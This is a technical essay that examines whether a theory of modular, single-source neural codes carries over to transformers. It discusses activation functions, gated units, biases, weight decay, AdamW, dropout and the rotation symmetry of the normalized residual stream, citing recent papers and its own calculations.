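Softplus and tanh matter here mainly for recurrent networks. GELU and SiLU look like smoothed ReLUs, but *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that both are negative for every negative input. As the input falls below zero, each function drops to its lowest value, at about $t=-0.75$ for GELU and $t=-1.28$ for SiLU, and then rises back towards zero.

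### What current models use

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with feedforward blocks made of units like those above. Noam Shazeer proposed SwiGLU and GeGLU for these blocks in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). SwiGLU has since become standard in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as examples. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU (Gerstner and Schütze, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unconventional SwiGLU with clamping and a residual connection. Clamping limits the size of an output, but the output can still be negative.

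NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family is an exception. The expert layers in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) use squared ReLU, so their units are never negative. *Training nGPT* (2026) gives squared ReLU as the activation function of the Nemotron 3 architecture, and the family's largest model has 550 billion parameters (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). But *Training nGPT* also compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU in nGPT, a transformer variant with normalized weights, and found a lower loss with SwiGLU. The gap widened to about 1 percent of the training loss, and the paper recommends SwiGLU as nGPT's default.

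Squared ReLU also fails the assumption that the code is affine. A ReLU that clips nothing is affine, but a squared ReLU that clips nothing is still quadratic. If its total input is $s_1+s_2+b$ and always positive, its output contains $s_1^2$, $s_2^2$ and $s_1s_2$ terms, so the theorems about affine codes don't apply.

### A floor slightly below zero

GELU's lowest output is −0.17 instead of zero. To see what this changes, we can keep the affine code of Theorem 1 and require only that every activity stay above −0.17. The calculations in this part are not in the papers.

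As before, the sources are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The mixed unit $0.8s_1-0.6s_2$ reaches −1.4, so it now needs a bias of 1.23 instead of 1.4, and its energy is 0.33 + 1.51, or about 1.85. Two single-source units with weights 0.8 and 0.6 need biases of 0.63 and 0.43, and their combined energy is about 0.92. At full strength, two single-source units still have much lower energy than two mixed units, 2.04 against 3.69.

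With the weights divided by ten, the mixed unit $0.08s_1-0.06s_2$ never falls below −0.14, so it needs no bias, and neither do the single-source units. Both codes have an energy of about 0.003, so neither is preferred any longer.

With a floor at zero, shrinking a code changes all of its energies in the same proportion, so the better code stays better. With a negative floor, the size of the activities matters, and this has two consequences:

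- **The price of weights now matters.** If the coefficient $\lambda$ on weight energy is small, the cheapest codes have small activities and large readout weights. With two units for the two uniform sources, every rotation of the code ties once $\lambda$ is below about 0.00007. In the original theory, $\lambda$ had no effect on whether units mix.
- **Width matters too.** A layer can replace one unit with $n$ copies, each carrying $1/\sqrt n$ of its strength, without changing the total variance or weight energy. With a floor of −0.17, 35 copies of each full-strength single-source unit need no bias. The mixed units with weights 0.8 and 0.6 need 68 copies each. Once the layer has 136 units for these two sources, the two codes cost the same.

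The floor is a simplification, because a real GELU unit is curved near zero and isn't exactly affine. It can also use the same trick as a rectified pair of ReLUs. Since $\Phi(t)+\Phi(-t)=1$,

$$\mathrm{GELU}(t)-\mathrm{GELU}(-t)=t$$

and SiLU has the same property. Two units with opposite inputs can therefore carry any signed quantity exactly, without a bias.

With GELU, single-source and mixed pairs no longer use exactly the same activity energy. For the two uniform sources, pairs rotated by 45 degrees use about 5 percent more than single-source pairs (0.456 against 0.435). If each source is zero 90 percent of the time, the rotated pairs use about 9 percent less. GELU therefore creates a weak preference, but whether it favors single-source or mixed pairs depends on the distribution of the sources.

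### Gated units have no floor

A SwiGLU unit's output is strongly negative whenever its gate is large and its value is strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze also point out that reversing the signs of a unit's value weights and output weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a gated unit's activity is therefore arbitrary.

The bias argument does not apply without a lower bound on a unit's activity. If the gate stays constant and the value is a weighted sum of the sources, the unit behaves like a linear unit with no nonnegativity requirement, so a single-source code and its rotations have equal energy.

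Gating still creates a privileged basis, meaning that individual units differ from arbitrary directions in activity space. Dorrell and colleagues explain that nonnegativity does this by breaking rotational symmetry. In a gated layer, the unit-by-unit product breaks that symmetry. Suppose two units compute $g_1v_1$ and $g_2v_2$. If we rotate the gates and the values by 45 degrees, the first product becomes $(g_1+g_2)(v_1+v_2)/2$, which contains $g_1v_2$ and $g_2v_1$. The layer now generally computes something different, and rotating its outputs does not undo the change.

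A privileged basis can lead training to treat units differently from other directions, but not necessarily to give each unit one source. The most direct way for the layer to multiply two sources is with a mixed unit, whose gate reads $s_1$ and whose value reads $s_2$. Gerstner and Schütze found many units in 12 language models whose gate and value weights are roughly orthogonal. They argue that the gate and value often detect the same concept anyway, which they call double checking. Orthogonal weights therefore don't show that a unit is mixed.

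Gated units also have trouble being affine when they have no biases. For a bias-free SwiGLU unit $h$, reversing the input $x$ reverses both $g$ and $v$, which gives

$$h(x)+h(-x)=g\,v$$

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) describes a way to recover a block's weights that relies on splitting the responses at $x$ and $-x$. For small inputs, a unit's output is close to $gv/2$, which has no linear term. This matters for the modularity theory because the unit can carry a source linearly only if its gate stays roughly constant, and a bias-free unit has to get that constant from its input.

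### What can replace a missing bias?

Nemotron 3 Nano has no biases on its linear layers, and Gerstner and Schütze note that OLMo, another open model, also lacks them. Shazeer left biases out of the transformer versions of gated units, and the SwiGLU block in *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) has none either.

If nothing replaces the biases, the code is $z=Ms$. When the data contain both $s$ and $-s$, a linear unit that is positive at one is negative at the other, so the code can be nonnegative only if every unit always outputs zero. Sparse nonnegative features avoid this problem because their single-source units need no bias.

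When a network does have biases, common optimizers apply weight decay to them unless the engineer excludes them. This adds a penalty proportional to the squared bias. Among affine codes with nonnegative activities, the penalty favours single-source units. For example, the squared biases of the pair $s_1+1$ and $s_2+1$ total 2, while those of the mixed pair with weights 0.8 and 0.6 total 3.92. Decay on the biases can therefore distinguish a modular code from its rotations even if the objective doesn't penalize activity, whereas decay on the weights alone cannot.

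A constant direction in the layer's input can also act as a bias. If one component of the input always equals $c$, a weight of $b/c$ on it adds $b$ to the unit's total. This adds $b^2/c^2$ to the weight energy, so the same bias requires more energy when $|c|$ is smaller. Decaying an ordinary bias at the same rate as the weights is equivalent to having $c=1$.

These penalties on biases also make rectified pairs more attractive, because such pairs need no bias. For two uniform sources, the value of $\lambda$ above which raised biases are better than rectified pairs rises from 2/9 to 1/3 when $c=1$. If $c$ is below about 0.58, raised biases are never better. Neither this calculation nor the one for decay comes from the papers. Penalizing biases therefore strengthens the preference for single-source units among codes with raised biases, but it can push a ReLU layer towards rectified pairs, where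 single-source and mixed units do equally well.

Normalization can supply the constant. Standard layer normalization rescales a layer's input and then adds a learned offset, which is the same for every example. Each unit's weights can turn this offset into a bias, and a larger offset lets smaller weights produce the same bias. Root mean square normalization, which both Nemotron 3 Nano and gpt-oss use, normally has no offset. Any constant must then already be in the incoming vector, and the rescaling makes its size vary with the rest of that vector.

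### Experiments that change only the activation function

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units using four activation functions. The inputs formed 25 clusters, and the correct output depended on a different coordinate in each cluster. The training data did not include cluster labels. The units had biases, and training minimized prediction error with a weight decay of $10^{-6}$.

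They counted a unit as specialized if its weights lay close to the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and its predictive direction. For gated units, both sets of weights had to meet this test. They then measured how much of each specialized unit's squared activity came from its own cluster. A second experiment used 50 clusters whose directions overlapped.

| Activation function | Active units that specialized, 25 clusters | Of those, mostly active on their own cluster | Active units that specialized, 50 clusters | Of those, mostly active on their own cluster |
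|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% | 22% | 99% |
| GELU | 78% | 46% | 75% | 65% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 96% | 75% | 99% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 72% | 40% | 69% |

Specialized units were more selective with ReLU than with GELU, and more selective with ReGLU than with SwiGLU. The same was true in a third experiment with three predictive directions per cluster. A likely explanation for this difference is that ReLU and ReGLU units can output exactly zero on all the other clusters. Nonnegativity cannot explain it, because ReGLU outputs can take either sign.

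Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of active units that were both specialized and mostly active on one cluster. ReLU had the lowest share in both experiments, about 10 percent with 25 clusters and 22 percent with 50, so the results don't show that it produces the most selective layers overall. Its share is low partly because many more of its units remained active. In the first experiment, 3,879 ReLU units met the criterion for being active, compared with 249 to 431 for each of the other functions.

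Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified version of the task, the units of a bias-free ReLU network align with single clusters early in training if the initial weights are small enough. The proof assumes training without an activity penalty or weight decay, so this kind of specialization doesn't require the theory's energy costs. A specialized unit can respond to both an input's cluster and the predictive coordinate within that cluster. These are two sources, so the specialization isn't single-source coding.

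Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network had 2,000 hidden units and no biases, and training used weight decay. With GELU, the weights of each surviving unit settled on one dominant frequency, meaning that they rose and fell in a regular wave as the input number increased. ReLU gave similar results, so the small negative part of GELU made little difference in this task.

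Tanh networks generalized poorly, but probably not because tanh can be negative. Wang and colleagues trace the useful part of early learning to the second-order term in the activation function's expansion around zero, which GELU has and tanh lacks. A purely quadratic activation function generalized well, while a linear one could barely fit the training data. ReLU has no such expansion because of its kink at zero. A leaky ReLU would better test whether negative outputs matter, since it allows them and has a similar kink.

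Even a clean result on that test would provide little evidence about single-source coding. Each hidden unit adds a wave that depends on the first number to a wave that depends on the second, and then applies the activation function. A unit with a single frequency therefore still mixes the two numbers, and mixing is useful for this task because the answer depends on both numbers together.

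## Is weight decay the energy cost that the theory minimises?

The 2024 theory minimises activity energy plus $\lambda$ times weight energy, over nonnegative codes that a linear readout can decode without error. An engineer who trains a network with weight decay usually minimises something closer to

$$\frac1N\sum_{i}\text{loss}\left(f(x^{(i)}),y^{(i)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where $f(x^{(i)})$ is the network's output for example $i$, $y^{(i)}$ is the correct output and $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. Weight energy appears in both objectives. The ordinary one has no activity term, and it trades errors off against small weights instead of forbidding them.

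Weight decay restrains activity to some extent, because a unit with small input weights varies little. If uncorrelated sources of equal variance reach a layer along orthogonal directions, the total variance of an affine code is proportional to the sum of its squared input weights. But a modular code uses less energy than its rotations only because its squared mean activities are smaller, and decay on the weights alone does not penalise those.

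### Why squared decay favours few distinct units

Let $w$ be the list of a ReLU unit's input weights and $v$ the list of its output weights. Multiplying $w$ and the bias by a positive number $\gamma$ and dividing $v$ by $\gamma$ leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but the penalty on the two lists becomes $\gamma^2\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2/\gamma^2$. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, and its value is then $2\|w\|\|v\|$. At any minimum of the training objective, a unit's input and output weights therefore have the same length, a result that *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls the neural balance theorem. With every unit balanced, the whole penalty becomes

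$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k\left(\|w_k\|^2+\|v_k\|^2\right)=\lambda\sum_k\|w_k\|\,\|v_k\|$$

The product $\|w_k\|\|v_k\|$ measures the strength of unit $k$, and it enters the sum unsquared. Statisticians call such a penalty a lasso. A lasso tends to set many strengths to exactly zero, whereas a squared penalty shrinks everything a little. Two identical units of half strength incur the same penalty as one of full strength, so the lasso favours few distinct units but doesn't discourage duplicates.

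*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) traces the balance observation back to 1998 and proves that, for $N$ training examples, some optimal network with one hidden layer has at most $N^2$ units, however many inputs and outputs it has. This is no restriction for a large data set, but the paper's bound for deep networks is much tighter when the data occupy few dimensions at the layer in question. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) shows that, in networks made of parallel branches with $L$ layers each, weight decay acts on the branches' strengths raised to the power $2/L$, so it favours few branches more strongly as $L$ grows.

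The argument works for leaky ReLU and linear units too, but not for GELU, because scaling a GELU's input changes more than the scale of its output. In a SwiGLU unit, scale can move between the value weights and the output weights, but not to or from the gate weights. In a ReGLU unit it can move among all three sets, and the same minimisation gives a penalty proportional to the two-thirds power of the unit's strength. (The statements about gated units are direct calculations, not results from the papers.)

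### Neuron condensation

Training may not find a sparse solution even when one exists. *PathProx* (2022) introduces an algorithm that works directly on the product form of the penalty and tends to reach sparse solutions. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies whether ordinary gradient descent also reaches them. In condensation, the input weights of many units, including their biases, converge on a few shared directions, so a wide layer behaves like a narrow one.

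Their main experiment trained a network with one input and 200 ReLU units on four data points. The target function was flat in the middle and rose on both sides, and two ReLU units could represent it exactly. The initial weights were large, which normally lets a network fit its data without the units' directions changing much. Training ran for 80,000 updates on the full data set, with a decay of 0.001 on all weights and biases.

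The data loss reached its minimum after 447 updates, while the units' directions were still widely scattered. The units' strengths then shrank until about update 16,000. After that, the strengths barely changed, but the directions condensed at a roughly exponential rate into two dominant groups and a weak group whose output was nearly constant. The same network without weight decay fitted the data just as quickly, but its directions never condensed. They did condense in a network with small initial weights and no weight decay, so weight decay is one of several ways to produce condensation.

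Weight decay changes the units' directions only indirectly, because shrinking a list of weights does not change its direction. Decay keeps the network from fitting the data perfectly, and the small remaining error turns each unit towards a direction in which its response correlates most strongly with that error. As the units' strengths shrink, the error grows and turns them more strongly. Xu and colleagues prove that the correlation has at most $4n$ peaks and troughs for $n$ data points, so the units can gather around only finitely many directions. Their proof that a group of units contracts assumes that the units are already balanced and close to a slowly moving peak or trough.

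None of this shows that sources separate. The networks took a single number as input, so there was only one source and no unit could have mixed sources. The analysis also does not establish that the condensed directions match those in the target function, and for targets with three bends the networks ended up with more directions than the target required.

Xu and colleagues also trained a small transformer twice from the same initial weights, once without weight decay and once with a decay of 0.8, on a task that required combining two arithmetic operations. With decay, the rows of its query and key matrices aligned into groups, and accuracy was much higher on two combinations left out of the training data. Those matrices belong to the attention layers and have no activation function, so we can't tell from this result what happened to the feedforward units.

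### Few distinct units can still be mixed

Suppose a network only has to output $s_1+s_2$. One mixed unit that adds the sources has an input weight vector of length 1.41 and an output weight of 1, so its strength is 1.41. Two single-source units have a total strength of 2, so weight decay favours the mixed unit. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the task doesn't require the layer to preserve both sources.

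With several outputs, the penalty on a unit depends on the length of its output weight vector. If two outputs need the same feature at strength 1, the penalty is $\sqrt2$ for one shared unit and 2 for two separate units. Weight decay therefore encourages solutions in which each unit contributes to every output, rather than solutions with separate units for each output, an effect Shenouda and colleagues call neuron sharing. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) adds that training on several tasks at once can give very different solutions from training on each alone, even if the tasks are unrelated. A unit that feeds ten outputs may still respond to only one source, so sharing does not imply mixing. But sharing does count against the idea that weight decay gives each output its own units.

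The most direct comparison uses the theory's own task, which is to recover every source. The table shows the product penalty for two sources that are uniform between −1 and 1 and reach the layer along orthogonal directions. The output bias is not penalised. These figures are not from the papers.

| Code | Total strength, biases exempt from decay | Total strength, biases decayed |
|---|---|---|
| Two single-source units with raised biases | 2.00 | 2.83 |
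| Two mixed units with raised biases, rotated by 45 degrees | 2.00 | 3.46 |
| Three mixed units with raised biases, 120 degrees apart | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| Single-source rectified pairs | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Mixed rectified pairs | 4.00 | 4.00 |

If the biases are exempt from weight decay, the first three codes tie, and no affine code can do better. One of the tied codes has three units, so weight decay doesn't favour the smallest number of units here. If the biases decay too, the single-source code has the lowest penalty. The same happens with two sparse features between 0 and 1. Single-source units have a total strength of 2.00 whether or not the biases decay, while units for the sum and the difference have 2.00 if the biases are exempt and 2.22 if they decay.

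The value in the first column is twice as large for rectified pairs as for raised biases, so weight decay can push a ReLU layer towards the affine codes that the theorems assume. However, weight decay omits the energy term that makes those codes modular.

### AdamW does not minimise a squared penalty

The balance theorem describes minima of an objective that contains the squared weights. Most large language models are trained with the AdamW optimiser, which is not known to minimise any such objective. Its predecessor, Adam, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the objective includes the penalty on squared weights, Adam divides the penalty's gradient as well, so weights with large gradients decay less. AdamW instead takes Adam's step on the loss alone and then shrinks every weight by the same fraction.

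Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, analysed AdamW training on the full data set, with a learning rate that never increases but whose sum over time is infinite, and with past gradients averaged over no longer a period than their squares. They showed that if AdamW converges under these assumptions, it converges to a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for minimising the plain loss while keeping every weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$.

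In the long run, Adam's normalised step is at most about 1 in size, while weight decay shrinks the weight by $\lambda$ times its value. The two can balance only if the weight is no larger than $1/\lambda$. A weight that settles strictly inside this range must have a loss gradient of zero, so at that point the decay does not reduce accuracy to make the weight smaller. But with a squared penalty, every nonzero weight settles where a nonzero loss gradient offsets the decay.

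A decay coefficient of 0.1, a common choice for language models, allows weights of up to 10 in magnitude, and few individual weights are likely to get that large. The small transformer's coefficient of 0.8 allows weights of up to 1.25. Where weights do reach the bound, it may favour units that mix sources. Suppose each weight can be at most 1 in magnitude and each input coordinate carries one source. Two single-source units then have encoding vectors of length at most 1, while units that carry $s_1+s_2$ and $s_1-s_2$ can have encoding vectors of length 1.41 under the same bound. This is inferred from the shape of the bound, and Xie and Li did not test it.

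Real training uses small random batches and stops after a finite time, so it may not come close to this limit. AdamW shrank the attention weights in Xu and colleagues' transformer, but a network trained with AdamW is not guaranteed to minimise weight energy. Neither the balance theorem nor the lasso argument automatically applies to such a network.

### Weight costs when the inputs overlap

Even a true squared penalty can favour mixed units over single-source units. The comparisons above assumed that the sources reach the layer along orthogonal directions. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, a single-source unit needs longer input weights because it has to cancel the other source's contribution. For a layer that reconstructs its input, two single-source units then have a total strength of 2.10, compared with 2.00 for two mixed units aligned with orthogonal directions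 of the input.

The 2026 theorem by Dorrell and colleagues combines this effect with activity energy. The data still have to surround an ellipse, but for inputs $x=As$ the matrix that defines it becomes

$$F=\lambda D^{-2}A^{T}A\,D^{-2}-\lambda(A^{T}A)^{-1}-\Sigma$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the sources, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that contains the best strength for each source in a modular code. The diagonal of $F$ still contains the squared minima of the centred sources, so the overlap changes only the off-diagonal entries.

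The overlap between two columns favours encoding vectors that overlap with the same sign. The ranges of the sources also favour one sign or the other, and the two effects can cancel when they favour opposite signs. For the square with the corner $(-1,-1)$ missing, for example, the optimum is mixed when the inputs are orthogonal, because a unit for $s_1+s_2$ needs no bias. If the inputs have a dot product of −0.3, the formula gives a modular optimum for $\lambda$ between about 0.40 and 0.74. Below that range the saving in activity still causes mixing, and above it the weights cause mixing of the opposite sign. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed numerically that overlap caused mixing in one data set and prevented it in another.

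An objective with weight decay and no activity cost corresponds to the limit of very large $\lambda$. In that limit, any overlap between the inputs makes the best affine code mixed, even if the sources are independent. This is a serious obstacle to applying the theory to hidden layers, because features that outnumber a layer's input dimensions cannot all lie along orthogonal directions.

### Rare combinations when errors are allowed

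In the 2024 example by Dorrell and colleagues, one corner of the square held 1 percent of the data and determined the optimum only when errors were heavily penalised. Ordinary training weights each error by how often it occurs, so rare combinations of source values can have little or no effect on the solution.

Weight decay implies a cutoff for such rare cases, which a short calculation can estimate. Suppose a ReLU layer decodes the three common corners exactly but decodes the rare corner $(-1,-1)$ as $(0,0)$. A spare unit that is active only at the rare corner could correct this. If the corner has probability $p$ and the unit has strength $a$, the corner adds $2p(1-a)^2$ to the mean squared error and the unit adds $\lambda a$ to the penalty. The sum is smallest at $a=1-\lambda/(4p)$ if $p$ exceeds $\lambda/4$, and at $a=0$ otherwise. With $\lambda=0.001$, the unit lowers the sum only if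 the corner makes up more than one in 4,000 examples. The calculation covers only one way of correcting the error, but it shows how a corner can be present in the data and have no effect on the trained code.

The 2026 paper extends the ellipse test to objectives that penalise activity, weights and reconstruction error together. In its numerical example, Dorrell and colleagues found that, on the same data, a lightly regularised network was modular and a more heavily regularised one was mixed. Increasing weight decay is therefore not a reliable way to obtain single-source units.

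Forty yes-or-no sources have more than a trillion combinations, so no ordinary data set contains all of them. The modularity test doesn't need every combination, however. A unit that adds two nonnegative features uses little energy only if they are rarely both absent. Sparse features are both absent most of the time, so the most important combination for the test is common.

The advantage of separating sparse features can still be tiny. Suppose two features each have strength 1 when present, and both are present on a fraction $r$ of the data. A unit that adds them has an activity energy $2r$ higher than two single-source units combined. If each feature independently appears once in 1,000 examples, $r$ is one in a million, and the difference is only 0.1 percent of the single-source units' energy. The modular code is still better under the theorem, but a slight tolerance for errors could outweigh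 this difference.

### Substitutes for an activity cost

Dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training, comes closer to the missing term. Suppose it silences each unit with probability $\delta$ and scales up the rest to keep the average output the same. With a linear readout and squared error, the random silencing increases the expected loss by

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_k\|v_k\|^2\,\langle z_k^2\rangle$$

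The dropout term is activity energy with each unit weighted by its squared output weights. For the two uniform sources with output weights of length 1, the term is 2.67 for single-source units with raised biases and 4.59 for the mixed pair with weights 0.8 and 0.6, which equal the activity energies of those codes. Dropout therefore penalises the squared means that weight decay misses. But a network can avoid most of this penalty by using more units. Replacing a unit with $n$ equal copies, each with $1/\sqrt n$ of its activity and output weights, divides the dropout term by $n$ and leaves the activity energy unchanged. Xu and colleagues report that earlier work found dropout also causes condensation, even from large initial weights.

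Adding random noise of a fixed size to each activity instead increases the expected squared error in proportion to the squared output weights, whatever the activities are. A network can reduce this added error by making its activities larger and its output weights smaller, so the noise does not penalise activity.

The most direct substitute is to add the average squared activity to the training loss, as Dorrell and colleagues did in their experiments with nonlinear networks. They also point to autoencoders that combine strong weight regularisation with hidden units that can each take only a few values. They regard this restriction as a counterpart of nonnegativity and activity costs, because it also singles out individual units and limits how much information each can carry.

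Published recipes for the main training phase of large language models typically specify AdamW and weight decay, often leave out dropout, and rarely mention a penalty on hidden-unit activity.

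## Can the theory say anything about a residual stream with layer normalization?

Besides its hidden units, a transformer could encode sources in its residual stream or in the vectors inside its attention heads. Neither is constrained to be nonnegative, as the theory requires, and normalizing the stream also changes the effect of the energy penalties.

### Inside a transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a row of a learned embedding table. Each transformer block has an attention layer and a feedforward layer. Both read a normalized copy of the stream and add their output to the original. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe the version in the Llama models, which many other open-weight models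 follow:

$$h_{i+1}=h_i+F_i\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)\big),\qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt d\;\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Here $h_i$ is a token's stream vector before layer $i$, and $F_i$ is what the layer computes.

A feedforward layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the normalized vector by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies an activation function to get the activities $z$ of its hidden units, and adds $W_{\text{out}}z$ to the stream. The layer usually has three or four times as many hidden units as the stream has coordinates.

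An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its heads uses separate matrices to turn every token's normalized vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot products of a token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens determine nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream.

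A source could therefore have its own coordinate in the stream, its own hidden unit, or its own coordinate in a head's queries, keys or values. Of these, only the hidden units each pass through an activation function separately. The stream is the sum of an embedding and many matrix products, whose weights can have either sign. Nothing clips this sum, so its coordinates can be negative. Queries, keys and values are also unclipped and can be negative.

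### The stream can be rotated

When activations can be negative, a single-source code and its rotations have equal activity energy. In a transformer with RMS normalization, rotating the residual stream also leaves the network's outputs unchanged, provided the weights are rotated to match.

Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. RMS normalization only rescales a vector by its length, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qh)=Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$. Now rotate the embeddings by $Q$, replace every matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to the stream with $QW_{\text{out}}$, and replace every matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from it with $W_{\text{in}}Q^{T}$. The stream becomes $Qh$ throughout the network, and each reading matrix produces

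$$W_{\text{in}}Q^{T}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qh)=W_{\text{in}}Q^{T}Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$$

Rotating the residual stream, with matching changes to the matrices that read from or write to it, leaves the hidden units, the attention heads and the predictions the same. But a stream coordinate that used to carry only an object's size may now carry a blend of size and position. The rotation has to involve all of these matrices because every layer adds to the same stream, as *ARO* (2026) explains.

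In practice, RMS normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which would break the symmetry. But a matrix multiplication always follows, so we can absorb the gains $\gamma$ by replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and setting every gain to 1. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved the resulting invariance and used it to compress models. They rotated the stream onto its principal components and deleted the directions in which it varied least. This removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while preserving 99 percent of its zero-shot task performance. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same symmetry to run models with 4-bit numbers.

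The theory's activity energy and weight energy don't favor any rotation of the residual stream once the gains are absorbed into the weights. A rotation preserves the length of the stream vector at every data point and the sum of the squared entries of every matrix. If the gains remain separate parameters, weight decay can depend slightly on the choice of coordinates, because absorbing them changes the sum of the squared weights. The theory has no counterpart for this effect.

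Standard layer normalization (LayerNorm) first subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate. This removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, so LayerNorm does not commute with every rotation, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. It still commutes with every rotation that leaves the all-ones direction in place, so a stream of 768 coordinates has 767 dimensions that can rotate freely. The all-ones direction involves every coordinate equally, so singling it out doesn't favor any one of them.

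Rewriting the network removes even this exception. Ashkboos and colleagues build the mean subtraction into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream, so the stream always has mean zero. They move the gains and offsets into the next layer's weights and biases. The rewritten network uses RMS normalization, computes the same function and has the full rotation symmetry.

### Normalization fixes the activity energy

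The squared length of $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$ is $d$ for every token. The theory compares codes by their activity energy, but all codes have the same energy in this normalized vector, which later layers take as input. A penalty on that energy would therefore add the same constant to every network's loss.

A penalty on the stream before normalization would not help either. If we multiply the embeddings and all the matrices that write to the stream by 0.1, the stream shrinks to a tenth of its size and its activity energy falls to a hundredth. The next normalization restores the length, so the predictions don't change, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor. Normalization therefore removes the theory's trade-off between small activities and small readout weights.

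Normalization also mixes sources slightly. In a stream with only two coordinates, $h=(s_1,s_2)$, and $s_1=0.5$, the first coordinate after normalization is 1.41 when $s_2=0$ and 1.00 when $s_2=0.5$. The normalized coordinate depends on both sources, although each coordinate of $h$ depends on only one. In a wide stream, a single source usually contributes little to the total length, so the effect is small. Still, the input to later layers is not exactly an affine function of the sources, even if the stream is.

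### Weight decay before a normalization

If a layer's output goes straight into a normalization, multiplying the layer's weights $w$ by a positive number does not change the function that the network computes. Weight decay therefore can't simplify that function by shrinking $w$, but shrinking $w$ does make its direction change faster during training. Doubling $w$ halves the gradient, which makes each step a quarter as large relative to $w$. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) showed that plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore has an effective learning rate of $\eta/\|w\|^2$.

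*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) measured this effect with batch normalization, which normalizes each unit over a batch of examples. Without decay, the growth of the weights reduced the effective learning rate by a factor of 10 over the first 50 passes through the data. With decay, the rate stayed roughly constant during each stage of training. This difference explained nearly all of weight decay's improvement on new data.

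When the scale of the weights doesn't matter, gradient steps lengthen them and weight decay shortens them. According to *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019), the two effects balance when the effective learning rate reaches $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites a result by Li and Arora that an exponentially increasing learning rate can replace weight decay for these weights.

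In the transformer described above, this applies to the embeddings and writing matrices only as a group. Shrinking a single $W_{\text{out}}$ reduces that layer's share of the stream and changes the function. The reading matrices come after the normalization, so decay on $W_{\text{in}}$ has its usual effect on the hidden units. The formula also changes with Adam. Its steps hardly depend on the gradient's overall size, so doubling the weights halves the relative step instead of quartering it.

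McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that weight decay controls the scale of the residual stream. When they continued training from near the scale's peak, the median size of a coordinate kept rising without decay but fell with it, by 11 percent over the same period at a constant learning rate. The stream's scale hardly affects what the next layer computes, but gradients that pass back through the normalization are inversely proportional to it. Weight decay therefore affects training without providing the penalty that would favor single-source coordinates.

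### Why some coordinates stand out anyway

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. They found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes reached extreme values. This contradicts the expectation from the rotation symmetry that the stream's features should point in random directions, each spread over many coordinates.

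To measure this without choosing a threshold, they computed the kurtosis of each token's vector across its coordinates. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are much larger than the rest. The coordinates of a random direction in many dimensions follow a bell curve, so a stream with arbitrary coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the same activities lowered it to 3.

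Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the extreme values. Replacing LayerNorm with RMS normalization and a single shared gain did not remove them, so mean subtraction and separate gains could not be the only cause. They also trained a model in which a fixed random rotation separated the stream's coordinates from those in which the layers read and wrote. The model performed as well as before. Its stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used. This showed that the model did not need special coordinates in the stream, and it left the Adam optimizer as the main suspected cause.

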